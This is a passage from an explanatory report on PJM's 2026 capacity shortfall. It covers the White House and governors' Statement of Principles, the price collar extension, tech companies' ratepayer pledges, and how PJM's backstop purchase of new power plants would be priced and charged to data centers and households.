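The monitor argued that requiring data centers to bring their own power plants was the best way to handle uncertain forecasts. If a developer overestimated demand, it or its partners would lose money on the plant. Other customers would still share some risk, such as the cost of transmission lines built for the project, but they would not have guaranteed the plant's income.

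### Jobs, taxes and who receives them

The supplier that called PJM's first idea discriminatory also warned that it would "send away investment from our communities." PJM described data center growth as an opportunity to support economic development, and its board later refused to limit that growth. Data centers bring construction work and pay taxes, which can fund schools or lower residents' other taxes.

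Those benefits go mainly to the places that host data centers, while the capacity price can rise across the whole region. If data centers in Virginia raise the price everywhere by $10 per megawatt-day, a household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand pays about 91 cents more a month in either Virginia or Delaware. Only the Virginia household is likely to benefit from the local taxes the data centers pay.

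A state could use its tax revenue to lower its own residents' bills, but it has little reason to compensate households elsewhere. PJM cannot collect a Virginia county's taxes and send them to Delaware, but it can change how it charges suppliers for capacity. Any protection for households in other states would therefore have to come through those charges or from the data centers' own power plants.

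## January 2026: the White House and the governors step in

In November 2025, PJM's members failed to agree on rules for data centers, so the decision fell to PJM's board, which announced its plan on 16 January 2026. Hours earlier, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states had published the Statement of Principles. They urged PJM to offer new power plants 15 years of guaranteed income and to charge the cost to data centers.

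### Who signed and what each side wanted

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the National Energy Dominance Council's *Statement of Principles Regarding PJM* (2026) on behalf of the council, a White House body they lead. The signatures are dated 15 and 16 January. According to CBS News, three governors attended the ceremony beside the White House: Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland, both Democrats, and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican. Youngkin and New Jersey's Phil Murphy were about to leave office, so their successors would have to carry out what they had signed.

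Inside Climate News reported that Muriel Bowser, the mayor of Washington, D.C., which PJM serves, did not take part. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, attended the ceremony. According to the law firm Akin's *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction* (2026), the White House did not invite PJM, which apparently had no part in drafting the Statement.

*Shapiro backs plan with Trump admin to slow rising electricity prices* (Kramer, 2026) reports, citing an aide to Shapiro, that the White House came up with one of the two main requests, the special auction for new plants. Shapiro made the other, an extension of the price collar he had negotiated a year earlier, and would sign only if the administration supported it. The White House proposed the meeting, the signing and its support for the collar within one week.

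Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three plant owners had already suggested in the autumn that prices be fixed for several years, and several governors had already asked PJM to extend the collar. The governors now also promised to use their own powers to make data centers pay.

The administration disputed that data centers were to blame for high prices. The day before the ceremony, Wright told an energy conference that they were "not the problem." The Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) blamed clean-energy policies and said PJM had "forced" nearly 17 gigawatts of power plants to close from 2020 to 2025. PJM doesn't own power plants, and their owners decide when to close them.

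The administration had also been trying to stop offshore wind projects, and PJM had told a court that these efforts were hurting its ability to supply reliable power. On the day of the ceremony, a federal judge let construction resume on Dominion's $11 billion wind farm off Virginia.

### New plants with 15 years of income

The Statement asks PJM to hold a "Reliability Backstop Auction" for new capacity by September 2026 and to guarantee the winners' price for 15 years. PJM's board calls its version a backstop procurement.

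A long revenue guarantee makes a plant easier to finance. At $500 per megawatt-day, a plant with 1,000 megawatts of credited capacity earns $182.5 million a year from capacity. PJM's normal auction would guarantee that income for one year, but a 15-year contract would guarantee about $2.7 billion, close to what a gas plant of that size costs to build.

The administration said the plan would produce more than $15 billion of new plants. That figure comes from the Energy Department's announcement and not from the Statement, as Advanced Energy United pointed out. Aurora Energy Research's *PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) estimates what the money would buy if PJM spent it on large gas plants in Ohio:

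- If the contracts cover a plant's whole cost and the owner gives up its energy earnings for 15 years, each kilowatt needs about $2,300, and $15 billion pays for 6.5 gigawatts.
- If the contracts cover only capacity and the owner keeps its energy earnings, each kilowatt needs about $1,400, and $15 billion pays for 10.6 gigawatts.

Either amount would have roughly covered the shortfall in the December 2025 auction, but PJM's forecast implied a gap of up to 24 gigawatts by 2030, according to Aurora Energy Research.

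### Charging data centers

PJM has no direct relationship with most data centers, so the Statement sets out two steps for charging them. First, PJM charges suppliers that serve new data centers, unless those data centers have obtained their own new capacity or agreed to be cut off when power is short. Then state regulators create rate classes that pass the cost on to the data centers. The governors promised to "use all available authorities" to make this happen.

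Under the Statement, PJM would also divide any leftover cost among suppliers by their "remaining net short positions," meaning the capacity they need but have not secured, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026). For example, a supplier that needs 5,000 megawatts for its customers but has plants or contracts for 4,500 is short by 500. It could owe a share of the leftover cost even if it serves no data centers.

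The leftover cost could be large if many data centers qualify for an exemption. Suppose the new plants cost $1 billion a year and PJM expects data centers totaling 6,000 megawatts to share the bill, at about $167,000 per megawatt. If data centers accounting for 4,000 megawatts bring their own plants or agree to be cut off, the rest would have to pay $500,000 per megawatt to cover the whole cost. PJM could avoid this by buying less capacity, but only if it knew about the exemptions before it signed the contracts.

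The two steps also define the exemption differently. PJM is supposed to exempt data centers that have obtained *new* capacity, while the governors promised to exempt those that have "otherwise procured capacity," with no requirement that it be new. If a data center buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, PJM could charge the data center's electricity supplier for the backstop while the state exempts the data center. The supplier's other customers might then have to pay that charge.

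The administration's promises to households therefore went further than the Statement. The Energy Department's fact sheet said the plan would work "without the hard-working people of the Mid-Atlantic paying a dime." In the department's press release, *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026), Burgum promised to power the region "without charging its citizens a cent." In the release's list of measures, however, the department promised only that data centers would pay more for new plants than residential customers would.

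### Paying for unused power

The fact sheet says data centers should pay for new plants "whether they show up and use the power or not." This is the most important protection for other customers, because someone has to pay for a 15-year contract even if demand for AI falls.

It is also hard to enforce through a rate class, which applies only to a utility's customers. Suppose PJM buys 500 megawatts for a planned data center at $500 per megawatt-day. The cost is about $91 million a year, or $1.4 billion over 15 years. If the developer cancels the project, it never becomes a customer and the utility cannot bill it.

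The developer would have to sign a contract and post collateral before PJM committed to the plant. State large-load tariffs already use such terms, but mostly to recover the cost of power lines. The longest contract described earlier, in Virginia, lasts 14 years.

### The price collar and the other requests

The Statement asks PJM to keep the price collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030. This part matters most for existing plants and for the bills households were already paying. Charging data centers for new plants would not refund what they had already added to capacity prices. Until the new plants opened, the collar would be the only part of the Statement that directly held those prices down.

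The Pennsylvania governor's office estimated in *Governor Shapiro Secures Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap* that extending the cap would save $27 billion over the two years. As a rough check, PJM's later rerun of the July 2026 auction found that the price without a cap would have been $554.72 instead of $325, which implies a saving of about $11.6 billion in the first year. Savings in the second year would have to exceed $15 billion for the governor's estimate to hold.

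The collar also ends on 31 May 2030, before the new plants are likely to open. Aurora Energy Research assumed in its modeling that gas plants bought through the backstop would open between 2032 and 2034. Unless PJM extended the collar again or other supply arrived, customers could face uncapped prices for two years or more.

The Statement also asks PJM to count a large new customer in its forecast only if the customer has made a verifiable commitment, such as signing a service agreement or posting collateral. It asks PJM to take no more than 150 days to study each request to connect a power plant, and to reform the capacity market in time for the auction planned for May 2027.

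The signers wanted PJM to file the new rules with FERC without another round of debate among its members. "No further CIFP processes are necessary," reads a passage that Arushi Sharma Frank quotes in *Exploring the New Math Puzzle of a PJM Intervention* for CSIS, a Washington think tank. (CIFP is PJM's name for its fast-track process.)

### What force the Statement has

The Statement is not binding and, as the legal blog Gravel2Gavel noted, is not an executive order. Neither the White House nor a governor can change PJM's rules by signing a document. PJM could file the changes under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, or someone could try to force them through a section 206 case. Either way, FERC would have to approve the new rules.

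PJM took the first route for the price collar, filing the extension on 27 February in its *Proposal to Extend The Price Cap and Price Floor* (2026) and asking FERC to rule by 28 April. In the filing, PJM mentions the support of the White House and the governors but says its board "exercised its independent authority" after reading hundreds of comments. PJM also argued that the backstop weakened the case for very high auction prices, because developers hoping for long contracts were unlikely to offer many new plants in that year's regular auctions.

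The signers could still put pressure on PJM. In September 2025, Shapiro had threatened to pull Pennsylvania, the region's largest energy producer, out of PJM. The week after the signing, FERC commissioners praised the efforts to address PJM's shortage, according to E&E News' *FERC commissioners praise efforts to address PJM reliability crisis*, but their praise did not commit them to approving any particular rule. Aurora Energy Research noted that FERC had once ordered New England's grid operator to stop offering new plants multiyear fixed prices because the practice harmed competition.

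The governors also needed PJM for a legal reason. Courts had struck down attempts by New Jersey and Maryland to guarantee new plants a long-term price, ruling that only FERC may set wholesale prices. That objection should not apply to a purchase PJM makes under FERC-approved rules.

The governors' promise is also not legally binding, and their power to keep it varies. They can propose new laws and, in many states, appoint regulators, but commissions set the rates. States also have less control over data centers that buy power from competing retailers.

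In May 2026, PJM (2026) wrote to remind the governors of their promise. It warned that if states had no rules in place when PJM bought the capacity, other customers might have to pay for it. Uncertainty over who would pay could also lead to protests at FERC or deter participants.

### Why PJM needed new rules for an early purchase

PJM's rules already allowed a backstop purchase, but only after three capacity auctions in a row fell short of the reliability requirement. PJM could then ask FERC to approve the purchase. The December 2025 auction was the first to fall short.

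Waiting for a third shortfall would have taken until early 2027. The auction for 2028/2029 was due in the summer of 2026, and PJM planned to hold the one for 2029/2030 around January 2027, about 29 months before that delivery year. PJM could have asked FERC for permission only after both had fallen short. The delay might have been reasonable when a single shortfall could be a temporary problem, but by January 2026 PJM expected demand to keep growing faster than supply.

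The old rules were also too vague to use; Mills, the board's chair, called them "not sufficiently detailed." PJM still had to settle which plants could take part, how much capacity to buy, how to set the price and who would pay. PJM's *Problem/Opportunity Statement* (2026), which set out the task for members in April, therefore called for an earlier purchase and a way to carry it out.

### The board's letter

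The board had been considering its decision since the November vote, and its letter covers much of the same ground as the Statement.

| Subject | Statement of Principles | PJM board's letter | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plants | Auction by September 2026, with prices fixed for 15 years | Start work on a backstop procurement immediately; no purchase date or contract length | Agree on the need, differ on the details |
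| Who pays for them | Suppliers with new data centers first, then suppliers short of capacity | Staff to consider charging suppliers that are short because demand has grown | Similar aim, but the board leaves it open |
| Passing costs to data centers | Governors promise to make it happen | Suppliers may decide, consistent with state law | The board makes no promise |
| Demand forecasts | Count only customers with verified commitments | Require commitments, check for duplicates and let states review the figures | Largely agree |
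| Faster connections | Studies in 150 days or less | A separate ten-month track for some new plants, by August 2026 | Same aim, different methods |
| Cutting off data centers | Those that agree are exempt from backstop costs | Those without new supply are cut before customers paid to reduce demand | Statement silent on the order of cuts |
| Market reform | In place for the May 2027 auction | Analysis in the first half of 2026, then a work plan | Agree on a review, differ on the deadline |
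| Price collar | Extend for two years | Ask for comments by 30 January | Board undecided |

The fast connection track was open to plants and expansions that would add more than 250 megawatts of credited capacity, down from 500 megawatts in PJM's October version. The state had to promise to speed up its permits. The deposit would be $10,000 per megawatt for a developer with a data center customer and $20,000 for one without a customer. For a 500-megawatt plant, that is $5 million or $10 million, plus a study fee of $500,000.

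Data centers that brought no new supply could still connect. If PJM ran short of power, it would decide how much demand to cut, and utilities and suppliers would choose which customers had to cut back. The board expected such cuts to be rare and to last a limited number of hours a year, during which data centers could run their backup generators.

### Where the two plans differ on who pays

Both documents would put most of the cost on areas where data centers are growing, but they could treat individual suppliers differently. For example, a supplier might serve no new data centers but be short of capacity because a contract with a power plant has ended. It could owe part of any leftover cost under the Statement, but it would owe nothing under the approach that the board asked staff to consider, because growth did not cause its shortage.

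Suppose a supplier serves a new data center and already owns enough power plants to do so. The board's approach would not charge this supplier, because it has no capacity shortfall. The Statement would charge it unless the data center had obtained new capacity or agreed to be cut off. The Statement's approach fits cost causation better from the region's point of view, because the supplier could otherwise have sold its spare capacity to someone else.

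The exemption for data centers that agree to be cut off is harder to combine with the board's plan, under which every new data center without its own supply could be cut off early in an emergency. If being subject to that rule counted as agreeing to be "curtailable," none of these data centers would have to pay for the backstop, and the cost would pass to suppliers that were short of capacity. To prevent that, PJM would have to require a stronger commitment, such as a set number of hours when the data center must stop drawing power.

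The board decided to keep these data centers in the capacity auction but reserved the right to reconsider when designing the backstop. It did not want PJM to become a permanent buyer of long-term contracts. The letter does not say who should pay if a data center never opens. Neither document changes who pays for power lines. Sharma Frank warned that households' bills could still rise if utilities spread the cost of data centers' substations among all their customers.

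### How companies responded

A few days later, Shapiro's office published supportive statements in *Major Utilities, Large Power Producers, Leading Tech Companies, and Experts All Endorse*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the plan "a strong starting point." Google agreed that data centers should cover their own costs. Amazon said it was already paying its full energy costs. Amazon's claim doesn't account for how data centers affect the capacity price that everyone else pays, though it may be true of the company's own bills.

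None of these statements included a promise to pay for the new plants. But the Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) said that leading technology companies had "committed to funding" them. The Statement contains no such commitment, and no technology company signed it.

Plant owners could bid for the new contracts, but the collar would limit what their existing plants earned. Talen's chief executive, Mac McFarland, agreed that those who use electricity should pay for it but warned against dividing the costs in a way that drove data centers away. The utility PPL said it was "willing and able" to build plants itself, which would suit utilities that want to own generation again.

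Sharma Frank expected smaller data center companies to have the most trouble. Microsoft or Google could take on a 15-year obligation or build a plant to avoid one. A company that rents space to other firms under fixed-price contracts may lack the credit to take on the obligation and have no way to pass on the cost. Collateral requirements protect households if a company fails, but they also favor the largest technology companies.

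### Doubts about speed

The request for 150-day studies addresses only part of the delay. Utility Dive reported that roughly three-quarters of the about 44 gigawatts of projects PJM listed as under construction in October 2025 were still in engineering and procurement or on hold. Faster studies would not help those projects get turbines or permits. Jeff Dennis, a former Energy Department official who leads the Electricity Customer Alliance, told Kramer that the shortage of long-distance power lines was also causing delays.

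The Statement does not address the cost of connecting a plant to the grid, which can also stop a project. Aurora Energy Research gives the example of two gas plants proposed by the same developer. PJM estimated that connecting one would cost $86 per kilowatt, and that connecting the other, a 1,475-megawatt plant, would cost $878 per kilowatt, or about $1.3 billion in total. The developer withdrew the second project. A 15-year contract could cover such a cost, but whoever paid for the contract would then also be paying for the lines.

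The guarantee could also slow construction outside the backstop, because developers who were ready to build might wait for a 15-year contract instead of accepting a one-year price. Aurora Energy Research modeled a purchase of about 6 gigawatts and found that it would displace about 3 gigawatts of other new plants, half the amount bought. Analysts at Jefferies expected the one-time purchase "to snowball into more."

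Sharma Frank points out that new plants could lower energy prices for everyone. If data centers have already paid for a plant's construction, its owner can profitably sell power for little more than the cost of fuel. But lower prices would reduce the income of existing plants, and if some closed as a result, the region would lose part of the capacity it had gained.

### The preference for baseload plants

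Clean-energy groups liked the idea of charging data centers but worried about what PJM would buy. The administration wanted "baseload" plants, which can run around the clock, and contrasted coal, gas and nuclear power with wind and solar. Julia Kortrey of the advocacy group Evergreen Action called the omission of clean energy "glaring" and said clean energy was the fastest and cheapest way to add power. NRDC's Claire Lang-Ree said it would be unfair to let gas plants connect before the thousands of clean-energy projects already waiting.

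Some governors who had signed shared these concerns. Moore called for an approach that included solar, wind and nuclear power. In a joint letter to PJM's board, the governors of Illinois and New Jersey (2026) supported the plan but wrote that "the details matter" and that PJM must not sabotage the growth of clean energy. They also wanted states to have more influence over PJM's decisions.

PJM can get reliable capacity without restricting the purchase to baseload plants, which run around the clock. Gas, batteries and solar could compete for the same contracts based on their credited capacity. Batteries can also be quicker to build than gas plants, whose turbines were taking five to seven years to arrive, according to Aurora Energy Research. The case for baseload plants is stronger for supplying energy than for supplying capacity, because data centers use power day and night and batteries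 only store what other plants produce.

In February, the Maryland, Pennsylvania and Delaware consumer advocates asked PJM to add the protection of residential customers to its goals for the purchase. Their presentation, *Reliability Backstop Mechanism* (2026), listed the goals PJM had stated, including reliability, certainty of income for developers and faster connections.

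## February to July 2026: a plan to buy new power plants

No technology company signed the Statement of Principles, but several AI and cloud companies made their own promises about electricity costs in early 2026. PJM won an extension of the price collar and designed its backstop procurement, a one-time purchase of new capacity. Under the July design, new plants would receive payments for up to 15 years, and states would decide whether data centers or all customers cover the cost.

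### What the companies promised

Microsoft went first, on 13 January. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), it promised to ask utilities and state regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. It also promised to keep paying for the lines and substations the data centers need. It wrote that asking the public to pay more for electricity because of AI would be "both unfair and politically unrealistic." The commitment covers data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, but not space it rents. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) said it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals.

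On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a joint promise at President Trump's request. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies agree to do five things. Three of them concern who pays:

- They will build, bring or buy the power supply they need, from plants that are new or "otherwise additive," and pay its full cost.
- They will pay for all the new power lines and other delivery upgrades their data centers require.
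- They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for what is built for them whether or not they use the electricity.

The companies also agreed to hire and train local workers, and to make backup generators available during shortages where possible.

In *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, Trump (2026) went further and wrote that the companies "guarantee that data centers’ energy needs will not increase household electricity costs." The five commitments do not guarantee this in PJM, because they don't require a company's new power plant to be ready when its data center opens. If the data center opens first, it can raise everyone's capacity price even though the company is paying for the plant. OpenAI promised at the signing that it would not raise bills for "local residents," according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep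 Electricity Costs Down* (2026), but a data center in Ohio can raise the capacity price in New Jersey.

The pledge is voluntary. According to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*, it has no binding enforcement, independent audits, penalties or method for deciding whether a company has paid enough. Some signatories accept enforceable terms elsewhere. Google, for example, supports long-term contracts with minimum payments and collateral, which a utility can enforce in court.

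On 23 July, Trump opened the pledge to governors, state legislators, data center developers and power providers. The expanded pledge would cover 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026). Adding governors and utilities could matter because they influence the rates that data centers pay, though signing the pledge doesn't itself change those rates.

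Anthropic, which was not among the seven signatories, had made a broader promise in February in *Covering electricity price increases*. It would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and help bring new power plants online. Until those plants were running, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover the effect of its demand on other customers' prices. It was still "exploring" what to do about data centers where it only leases space.

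Covering price effects could be expensive. The market monitor's figures imply that data centers will cost other customers about $4.2 billion through the capacity market in 2028/2029, or roughly $196,000 per megawatt of data center demand. At that average rate, a 1,000-megawatt data center would owe about $196 million a year, on top of about $119 million for its own capacity. But when the price is already at the cap, one more data center doesn't raise it, so a company could calculate that it owes nothing. Anthropic's announcement does not give a method for calculating the amount.

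### The collar's extension

On 28 April, FERC extended the price collar to the auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030, with a ceiling of about $325 per megawatt-day and a floor of about $175. Without the extension, the ceiling would have risen to about $550, according to Power Magazine. FERC accepted the collar as a temporary way to keep prices stable while PJM worked on larger reforms, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

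Commissioner David Rosner voted for the extension but did not think it would solve the problem. In a statement published by FERC, he wrote that without changes to PJM's market and to state permitting and procurement rules, the extension would "only make the situation in PJM more challenging." He sympathized with those who had protested. He based his vote partly on PJM's plans for the backstop and for market reform, so the collar's legal justification depended partly on work PJM had not finished. PJM (2026) had told FERC that it would finish reviewing investment incentives with its members by the end of the year and then decide how the capacity market should work from 2030/2031.

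### PJM's doubts about its own market

On 6 May, PJM published a paper on the future of its markets. PJM argued that plants had become much more expensive to build and took more than twice as long as before, while federal and state policy kept changing. Many investors therefore would not commit money without years of guaranteed income, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM To Lead Market Reform Effort To Support Generation Investment and Reliability*. David Mills, PJM's chief executive, wrote that "the current situation is not tenable," Utility Dive reported.

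The paper also described the "credibility trap," in which investors don't build because they expect governments to hold prices down. That keeps supply short and prices high, which puts more pressure on governments to intervene. Raising the cap alone would not break this cycle, because investors would still doubt that the higher cap would last.

PJM outlined three ways out without choosing one:

- Keep one standard of reliability for everyone, but require most demand to be covered by long-term contracts signed in advance.
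- Let reliability differ between groups of customers or regions, so that some would lose power before others in a shortage.
- Rely less on the capacity market and more on the prices of energy and grid-balancing services.

Each would divide costs differently. Long-term contracts would protect households from sudden increases but could leave them paying for plants they turn out not to need. Offering different levels of reliability would let PJM stop buying capacity for data centers that accept more interruptions. Relying on energy prices would make wholesale costs jump during storms, as they did in January 2026, and how much of the increase households paid would depend on their supply contracts. *Powering Reliability Through Market Design* (Graf 2026), a presentation by PJM's chief economist, described price swings that make economic sense but put "unsustainable stress" on the agreement among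 states that lets the market function.

Critics used PJM's own reasoning to argue against the backstop. In a June presentation, Shanker (2026) argued that new supply was just beginning to respond to high prices and that the backstop risked "strangling" this response. Aurora Energy Research supported part of this argument, estimating that the backstop would displace half as much new capacity as it bought. But the region would still gain the other half, and the collar had already weakened the price signal Shanker wanted to protect.

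### Moving the purchase to September

In January, the White House and the governors had asked for an auction by September 2026. In April, PJM proposed to spend September to March helping data centers and plant developers sign private contracts, then hold the auction in March 2027. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said the plan did not match the January request. She was "a bit perplexed," according to E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking* (2026), and called 2026 a "make-it-or-break-it year for the market."

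PJM's board moved the auction up to September in a letter dated 19 May. Paula Conboy, who had succeeded Mills as the board's chair, wrote that waiting until 2027 created "a heightened reliability risk," according to E&E News' *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September* (2026). However, waiting would have let PJM see how many private contracts had been signed before it decided how much to buy.

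On 30 June, PJM's members approved a coalition's backstop plan (Howland, 2026, *PJM stakeholders advance data center backstop procurement plan*). It won more than two-thirds of the weighted vote, which none of the 12 proposals in November 2025 had done. The plan relied on buyers volunteering to subscribe for new capacity, which would have protected customers whose suppliers did not sign up. PJM's board rejected it on 27 July because it might not attract enough buyers to close the shortfall, and chose a compulsory purchase instead.

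### The July auction

By then, the shortfall had grown. The auction for 2028/2029, whose results PJM published on 14 July, left PJM 6,831 megawatts below its reliability requirement. The price reached the $325 cap everywhere, and the total cost was $16.4 billion, the same as in the December 2025 auction.

PJM bought about 3,700 megawatts more capacity than in December, largely because it had raised the ratings of existing plants. It also uses those ratings to calculate how much capacity it needs, which rose by about 3,600 megawatts. The physical changes were smaller. PJM's forecast of peak demand grew by 1,375 megawatts, mostly because of data centers and other large loads, while new and enlarged plants supplied only 525 megawatts.

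Without the collar, the price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, according to PJM. At the Chicago price, the example home with a peak share of 3 kilowatts would have paid about $71 a month for capacity instead of $30. The auction would have cost $13.3 billion more in total, and PJM would have bought only 77 more megawatts.

That is the clearest evidence so far of what the collar saves customers, although owners might have made different offers without it. The collar saved customers $13.3 billion but left the region as short of power plants as before.

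Demand had also set a record on 2 July, peaking at 168.2 gigawatts, nearly 3 gigawatts above the previous high, according to Lichtenberg. "Am I surprised that PJM failed to deliver? No, I am not," Swett told reporters after the auction, Utility Dive reported. She added that federal and state officials, utilities and companies shared the problem.

### How PJM would choose the plants

PJM filed its backstop plan with FERC on 31 July. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out a purchase in two parts.

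The first part is voluntary. On 9 June, PJM invited data centers and developers of new plants to find partners through the consultancy Charles River Associates. PJM expected the first matches in August and planned to continue the matching for six to nine months. A data center that signs a contract with a new plant reduces the amount PJM has to buy for everyone.

In the second part, PJM centrally buys whatever is still missing. It starts from the 6,831-megawatt shortfall and subtracts new plants that already have contracts or appear in state-approved utility plans. It also subtracts data centers that commit to cutting their use. If these subtractions totaled 1,000 megawatts, PJM would buy 5,831 megawatts. It planned to take offers and make these adjustments from 30 September to 21 October, and to announce the winners by 2 December.

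That leaves less than three months between the first expected matches and the deadline for reducing the target. A contract for a new gas plant can be worth billions of dollars, so many contracts might not be ready by then. PJM could then buy capacity for a data center that signs its own contract a few weeks later.

To take part, a plant must add to the grid's existing capacity, must not have sold capacity in an earlier auction, and must open by 1 June 2032. These rules exclude deals that only move an existing nuclear plant's output from the grid to a data center. A new plant can take over the grid connection of one that is closing. Groups of customers that promise to cut their demand can also compete, but they must identify the sites and have contracts for the full 15 years.

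PJM would rank qualifying offers first by opening date and then by price. It would choose a battery project that can open in 2029 over a cheaper gas plant that opens in 2031. This ranking fits the purchase's goal of ending a shortage quickly, but it doesn't favor the large "baseload" plants that the Trump administration wanted.

Each winner would receive the price it offered, so one expensive plant would not raise the price paid to every other plant, as it can in the normal auction. PJM would not limit individual offers, but the average accepted price, weighted by megawatts, could not exceed $555 per megawatt-day. For example, PJM could accept 3,000 megawatts at $480 and 1,500 at $705, which average exactly $555. Developers could still ask for more than they need if they expect few competitors, and they could use the published ceiling to estimate roughly how high they can go.

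The contracts run from June 2028 to May 2043. A plant that opens in June 2028 gets 15 years, but one that opens on the last permitted day gets only 11. At $555 per megawatt-day, the first plant would be guaranteed about $3 million per megawatt in capacity income, and the second about $2.2 million. Aurora Energy Research expected gas plants bought through the backstop to open between 2032 and 2034, so many might get 11 years or miss the deadline.

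Developers also carry risks. They pay for the grid upgrades their plants need and must include an estimate of that cost in their offers. They earn less if PJM later lowers their plants' capacity rating. If a plant is late, its developer owes 20 percent of the contract price for up to three years, after which PJM cancels the contract. Developers don't owe this charge if grid upgrades alone caused the delay. To cover possible late charges, the developer of a 500-megawatt project offered at $555 per megawatt-day would have to post about $61 million in collateral when bidding.

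### The top-up

A winning plant would have to sell its capacity in PJM's normal auction, where it would offer at $0 and receive the same price as every other seller. The backstop would then pay the difference between the plant's contract price and the auction price.

If a plant's contract price is $555 per megawatt-day and the auction price is $325, the top-up is $230. For 6,831 megawatts, that comes to about $574 million a year once all the plants are open. Under this kind of arrangement, called a "contract for differences," the plant's owner normally pays back the difference if the auction price rises above the contract price.

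| Auction price per megawatt-day | Yearly top-up for 6,831 megawatts at $555 |
|---|---|
| $100 | $1.1 billion |
| $175 | $950 million |
| $325 | $574 million |
| $555 | None |
| $700 | Owners pay back $360 million |

Most of these payments would come after the collar ends in May 2030, so $325 is only an illustration. If capacity stays scarce and expensive, the top-up will be small, but every customer will pay high prices in the normal auction. If capacity becomes cheap, perhaps because demand for AI is lower than expected, the top-up could exceed $1 billion a year. Whoever pays the top-up therefore takes the risk that the new plants turn out to be unnecessary.

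The top-up is also less than half of what the plants would receive. At $325, they would earn another $811 million a year from the normal auction. All customers, including households, would pay for that capacity according to their peak shares, even if data centers paid the entire top-up. PJM similarly estimates in its auction report that the July auction would have cost $0.8 billion more if there had been enough capacity to meet the target.

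In return, they would face a lower risk of blackouts, because there would be more capacity. They might also get the money back. If the new plants pushed the auction price down from $325 to about $310, the total cost of the normal auction would be no higher than before. But data center demand could use up the new supply and keep the price where it was.

### From PJM to the household

PJM would first divide the top-up among utility areas, in proportion to the large new demand each expects to add between the summers of 2026 and 2028. An area with 20 percent of that growth would be responsible for 1,366 megawatts and owe about $115 million a year. Its share would stay fixed for the whole contract, even if some of its data centers moved to another state or never opened.

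Within each area, the local utility would assign the megawatts to customers, following any instructions from the state. PJM would then charge the suppliers that serve those customers. If the utility made no assignment, PJM would divide the cost among all customers in proportion to their share of peak demand.

Suppose the area has 15,000 megawatts of peak demand, including 2,000 megawatts of new data centers.

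| Who the $115 million is assigned to | Home with a 3-kilowatt peak share | 500-megawatt data center |
|---|---|---|
| New data centers only | Nothing | $29 million a year |
| All customers | $23 a year | $3.8 million a year |

A new data center would pay even less at first under the second rule, because peak shares are based on the previous summer. If it opened in autumn 2028, the first summer that counted would be 2029, so its share would be zero until June 2030.

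The extra $23 a year is less than $2 a month, while the July 2024 auction added roughly $22 a month for a similar home. For most households, the capacity price will matter far more than how their state divides the top-up. But the extra cost could be higher in a small area with a lot of growth, or if the auction price fell.

PJM argues that it has no power to charge individual data centers. It is right that it cannot charge retail customers, but it could have made suppliers that serve new data centers pay by default. The Maryland Governor's Office (2026) had asked for this in April if PJM would not charge data centers directly. Under PJM's plan, data centers benefit unless states act to protect households.

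States may also find it hard to act without PJM's help. In June, lawyers for large industrial customers joined Pennsylvania's consumer advocate and an Illinois consumer group in asking for better data. *Positioning States for Success in Retail Cost Allocation* (Bruce, 2026) proposed a record of every large load behind the purchase and a separate line on PJM's bills for backstop costs, with an account under that line for each data center. Without this information, a state could order data centers to pay but struggle to calculate how much each one owed.

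The board agreed to create a registry of large loads and share billing data with states, but it did not promise separate accounts in its letter. In August, Mills (2026) told a group of state legislators that states "must take steps" to decide who pays.

PJM allowed two narrow exceptions. One was for utilities that states don't regulate, such as some owned by cities or cooperatives, if they could show they had no way to charge the large loads responsible. They needed written support from the governor, their regulator and the customer. The other was for areas that met their needs through state-legislated programs to reduce peak demand, like the one New Jersey had just adopted.

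### Ten billion dollars of collateral

To guarantee the top-up for 15 years, PJM would require suppliers to post $1.5 million for each megawatt assigned to them, or about $10 billion for the full 6,831 megawatts. The area with a 20 percent share would need about $2 billion.

These amounts are large compared with the expected payments. At an auction price of $325, the top-up is about $84,000 per megawatt a year, or $1.26 million over 15 years, so the collateral would more than cover the entire contract. It would be just enough if the auction price averaged about $281. PJM could reduce the requirement as the remaining obligation shrank.

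Collateral protects other customers if a supplier goes bankrupt, because PJM would otherwise divide the unpaid amount among the remaining suppliers in the backstop. But suppliers would pass the cost of collateral on to customers. If they paid a bank 2 percent a year to guarantee $10 billion, the fees would come to about $200 million a year, adding more than a third to the $574 million top-up.

The fixed $1.5 million collateral requirement applies only where a utility has assigned the megawatts. If the utility hasn't assigned them and PJM charges everyone, PJM can still ask a supplier for more collateral if the supplier looks like a credit risk. A state that makes data centers pay therefore triggers a large demand for collateral, which it might avoid by letting households share the cost. States could address this by requiring data centers to provide the collateral, as Virginia already does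 for its own contracts.

Under PJM's plan, a utility that quit PJM would have to pay its remaining share of the backstop in advance. Pennsylvania's governor had threatened to take his state out of PJM, which would become more expensive after the purchase.

### The plan against the January principles

| January request | Position at the end of July | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the auction by September 2026 | Offers due to open on 30 September, if FERC approved | Just met on paper |
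| Guarantee new plants' income for 15 years | 11 to 15 years, depending on opening date | Partly met |
| Charge data centers for the new plants | Charges follow growth as far as the utility area, then depend on states | Not secured |
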